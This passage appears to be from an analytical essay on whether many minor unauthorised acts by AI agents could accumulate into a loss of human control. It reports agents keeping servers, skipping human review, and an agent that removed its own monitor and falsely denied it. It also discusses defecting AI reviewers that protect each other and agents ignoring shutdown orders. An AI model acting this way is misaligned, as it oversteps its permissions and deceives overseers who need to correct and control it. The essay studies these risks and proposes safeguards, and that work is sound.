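Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that small disruptions caused by AI weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The insurer can illustrate her four stages. The first is a *perturbation*, such as an error in the unreadable premium program that makes flood cover too cheap. In the *propagation* stage, agents at other insurers copy the low price. In the *cascade*, the first agent takes the copied prices as confirmation and cuts its own price further. In the *transition*, one big flood bankrupts several insurers at once and banks stop lending on houses that nobody will insure, at which point correcting the original error would no longer help.

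Kasirzadeh's scenario takes place in 2040. Forged videos and targeted propaganda have ruined public debate, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust the news, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments struggle with crises at home.

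Hardly any of this involves defection, because the AI systems mostly do what somebody wants. People use them to manipulate, spy and attack, and employers use them to replace workers. The closest things to minor defections are their small background errors, which the crisis makes worse.

The structure of Kasirzadeh's argument applies to defections better than her scenario does. She expects accumulated disruptions to reduce society's capacity to correct itself, and the same reduction causes runaway growth in defections in the build-up and repair model. But the harms in her scenario are large and damage the same institutions, whereas forgotten servers at separate companies barely affect each other. The outcome also differs, since societal collapse and loss of control over AI could each happen without the other. A blackout across three continents would be a disaster for people, but it would also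 switch off many AI systems.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but not that a collapse would be permanent. She leaves the question of where the critical thresholds lie to later research, and hopes that simulations will test the hypothesis. For now, the hypothesis describes how small losses could become permanent but gives little reason to think they would.

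### Vague boundaries and tipping points

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to explain why small failures may not lead to reform. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks spent decades reducing their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so these shortages did not prompt stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough across the system, a shock could bring down many banks.

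The banks had passed a tipping point, where a system starts to behave differently. Once their cash reserves were too low, they could no longer recover from a shock, and it spread. Crossing a vague boundary involves no such change. If someone removes sand from a heap one grain at a time, there is eventually no heap, but no single grain's removal turns the heap into something else.

Vredenburgh describes a vague boundary in her discussion of the precautionary principle, which is roughly that governments should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. Each decision to build or use another AI system adds very little risk, so no single decision seems to justify a ban, even if all of them together would.

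One way to tell a tipping point from a vague boundary is to undo the last few steps. The boundary of a heap of sand is vague, and putting the last few grains back restores the heap to what it was a moment earlier. Past a tipping point, the damage continues even after the last few steps are undone, as it does in the build-up and repair model once effects run away.

The accumulation view can be right even if the boundary is vague. Some languages are lost for good, although there is no exact day on which an abandoned language becomes impossible to recover. Near a vague boundary, people who notice the problem late can usually still go back with somewhat more effort, but going back is harder after a tipping point. If nobody knows where a tipping point lies, someone deciding whether to allow one more step can't tell it from a vague boundary.

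Some definitions of loss of control set a far lower threshold. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) counts an agent as out of control once a single unauthorised action changes something in the outside world and no safeguard stops the change. This definition is useful in experiments because researchers can check the result without guessing the agent's intent. But it also means the insurer lost control when its agent kept a forty-dollar server, which is far below a decisive threshold.

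### Three possible thresholds

People might become unable to restore control if they could not switch AI systems off without intolerable harm, could not tell which systems were defecting, or had handed enforcement to defecting systems.

The cost of switching off AI systems rises as they become entrenched. Suppose that removing AI from a country's essential services would cost one week's national income today, and that this cost grows by a fifth every year. After 20 years it would be about 38 weeks' income, but no single year would stand out as the one when it became unbearable. The cost people will bear also depends on the alternative. Countries at war accept hardships that they would refuse in peacetime, so a country may accept a cost in an emergency that it would reject as a precaution.

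This boundary would become a tipping point if something irreplaceable disappeared, such as the last people who could restart the power grid without AI. A government could check for this danger by asking hospitals, banks and power companies to work without AI for a week each year. Vredenburgh notes that central banks now use stress tests in a similar way, to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. If the organisations in the drill could no longer get through a day, and extra money, staff and time for retraining made no difference, the country would have reached the threshold.

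In his 2023 talk, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people are more likely to understand an AI system if there are fewer systems and more human work goes into each deployment. Defectors therefore become harder to identify as agents spread, but people could reverse this by using fewer agents.

Failing to identify defectors accurately is also less dangerous if people can remove systems without losing much. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 agents defect, and a test flags 90 per cent of the defectors along with 10 per cent of the others. It flags 1,080 agents, only 90 of which are defectors. If replacements are cheap and reliable, the company can replace all 1,080 and get rid of most of its defectors. Even without a test, it could switch off all 10,000. People would lose control in this way only if they could not pick out the defectors and could not manage with every system switched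 off.

Auditors could look for this threshold by hiding known defectors among ordinary agents and trying to find them. Standard evaluations failed to catch "Hacker-Opus", which is a bad sign. But people would have reached the threshold only if no method, however slow or expensive, did better than chance.

A tipping point is most likely in enforcement, if AI systems help decide which systems do the reviewing. Imagine a large pool of AI reviewers, some of which defect and protect each other. In each round, three reviewers chosen at random decide who should fill each place in the pool, and the majority picks a reviewer of its own kind, defecting or honest. This procedure gradually removes defectors if they make up less than half the pool, but removes honest reviewers if defectors make up more than half. If 45 per cent of the pool defects at the start, the share falls to 43, 39 and then 34 per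 cent over three rounds. If 55 per cent defects, it rises to 57, 61 and then 66 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on defectors protecting each other. Merely careless reviewers would not systematically drive out honest ones. People could also sit on the panels or replace the whole pool.

People could test whether they control enforcement by ordering a hundred AI systems to stop and then checking by hand, for example by inspecting the machines in the data centres. They would have reached the threshold if the enforcing systems routinely reported orders as complete when they weren't, and every way of forcing compliance depended on those same systems. The OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor and denied it made a false report of this kind, but people found out.

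### Armies, courts and power stations

Petty defections seem unlikely to produce any of these conditions by themselves, because agents would need to take large steps to gain control of force, law or electricity. If agents misbehaved at every insurer in a country, the government could still send police, freeze bank accounts or cut the power to the data centres. Stealing servers would not give the agents an army, however many they stole. An agent that tried to seize a power station would be committing a major defection, and people would probably respond to it as one.

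An agent that people have already put in charge of running a power station doesn't need to seize it. Stix and colleagues expect even careful organisations to give AI systems wider permissions over time, including in defence, government and critical infrastructure, because it is profitable and their rivals do the same. If an agent operates the switch that cuts power to a data centre, ignoring one order to cut it takes no more effort than skipping the review of an insurance claim. It might look like a minor defection, even though far more depends on it.

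This reply weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it. An obedient agent in charge of the grid would cut the power when told to, so delegation is dangerous only if the agent also defects when that order comes. Agents in the police and the banks would probably also have to defect in the same emergency to leave a government with no options. People can also keep some controls out of agents' reach. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, and a power company could keep a hand-operated switch and staff who know how to use it. As long as such controls exist and work, the objection remains strong.

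### Whether AI gains are human losses

AI systems could also gain a good deal of power without people losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Illegitimate power over people comes at their expense, but power-to often doesn't. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential while patients become healthier. Instrumental convergence gives agents a reason to seek power-to, so it doesn't directly imply that humans will be disempowered.

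Bales describes three ways people could still lose power. AI systems might control people illegitimately, leave them unable to build good lives, or deprive humanity of its influence over the direction of civilisation. The third, which he calls disenfranchisement, is closest to the disempowerment that the accumulation view predicts. Bales thinks it is most plausible if some systems have goals that cover vast scales and long periods, and pursue them without limit. An agent whose only goal is to settle this month's claims has little reason to influence the direction of civilisation.

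Bales allows for something very like the accumulation view in his footnotes. Many systems with modest goals might each take a little and together leave people without the resources they need. They might also disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to. He says modelling such interactions would require a separate paper.

Locusts do so much damage because enormous numbers of them eat the same crops. If each agent kept one server costing forty dollars a month, it would take about two billion agents to cause the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise within a year.

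Bales's distinction also helps identify the defections that matter most. An agent that keeps a server increases its power-to at a small loss to its owner, who may well gain more from the agent's other work. An agent that skips human review, however, takes authority from the reviewers. Human control of AI systems is a form of power-over, so people can lose it even while AI makes everyone richer.

### How Soviet officials dismantled their own state

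The Soviet Union is a precedent for a powerful state losing control through many separate acts of disobedience. In *Stealing the State*, the political scientist Steven Solnick argues that it had only weak control over its officials even before Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the 1980s. Once the reforms began, officials openly seized the assets they were supposed to manage. Solnick compares this to a colossal bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money before the bank runs out.

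*The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China* (Solnick, 1996) uses the Communist youth league, Komsomol, as one example. Its leaders announced new financial rules in 1987, tried them in 56 large branches and then extended them to the whole organisation. By 1989 the finances of its different levels were almost completely separate. The leaders tried to protect the central funds, but by March 1991 the Lithuanian and Estonian leagues had shut down or broken away.

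In such a run, the officials don't need a shared plan, because each theft gives the others a reason to steal. An official who sees colleagues go unpunished learns that the organisation may not survive, and that anyone who stays loyal could end up with nothing. Suppose one official in a hundred will steal regardless of what the others do, a second will steal after seeing one successful theft, a third after seeing two, and so on. All one hundred end up stealing. But if the centre catches the first thief and takes everything back, nobody sees a successful theft and the other 99 stay honest.

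China decentralised more than the Soviet Union and also had widespread corruption, but its central institutions survived. According to Solnick, China's leaders kept their ability to monitor officials and their reputation for punishing them. New forms of mixed ownership also made seizing state property outright less attractive. The United States has also had large-scale tax evasion for decades, while employers have continued to withhold tax from wages. On Solnick's account, the Soviet state had tolerated lax control of its officials for years, and it collapsed when they stopped expecting punishment.

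The Soviet case shows how a state can lose large units one at a time. The officials already ran the organisations, so they did not have to capture them from outside. AI agents may one day be in a similar position if they run power grids.

But Soviet officials had more to gain than most AI agents do, since they could keep what they took after the organisation collapsed. They could also see what their colleagues were getting away with, whereas an agent at one company usually knows nothing about agents at another. Other explanations of the Soviet collapse put more emphasis on nationalism and economic crisis. The collapse was also not a decisive threshold for humanity, because the assets went to other people and new governments replaced the old one.

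### Small losses before a large shock

An intermediate possibility, between the accumulation view and the nuisance view, is that small defections never cross a decisive threshold themselves but make it easier for one shock or one deliberate attempt to cross it. The defections don't have to keep accumulating, as long as some of their effects are still present when a much larger problem arrives.

Stix and colleagues describe what they call a state of vulnerability, which resembles Carlsmith's idea of global vulnerability. Society enters this state when advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. People might create the vulnerability by handing critical work to AI, or AI systems might add to it by taking access that nobody meant them to have.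 Minor defections could contribute in the second way.

Stix and colleagues think an event that triggers a loss of control is very likely to come eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. Some malfunction is indeed very likely, but most malfunctions have no serious consequences. To cause a loss of control, a malfunction would have to occur in a system with dangerous access and get past every safeguard.

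Small defections could make it much more likely that all the safeguards fail together. Suppose three safeguards each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in an emergency. If they fail independently, all three fail in one emergency out of 1,000. If disabled alerts and missing records raise each chance to 20 per cent, all three fail in eight out of 1,000. Dung and Mai point out that layered protection depends on how uncorrelated the failures are. If the same fault disables all three safeguards in 10 per cent of emergencies, all three fail in 100 out of 1,000.

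The intermediate view accepts much of the nuisance view, including that small defections may cause fairly steady losses in ordinary years. But those losses can be a poor measure of the danger. A disabled monitor may cause no losses for years but matter a great deal during an attack, while stolen servers cost money every month and may make no difference during one.

The intermediate view would be wrong if people repaired most defections before an emergency came, or if the emergencies that threatened human control were so severe that a few missing alerts made no difference. The view is most plausible for accidents and attacks that people would otherwise barely have contained. If companies with many unrepaired defections took longer to recover from ordinary cyberattacks than similar companies with few, that would be modest evidence for it.
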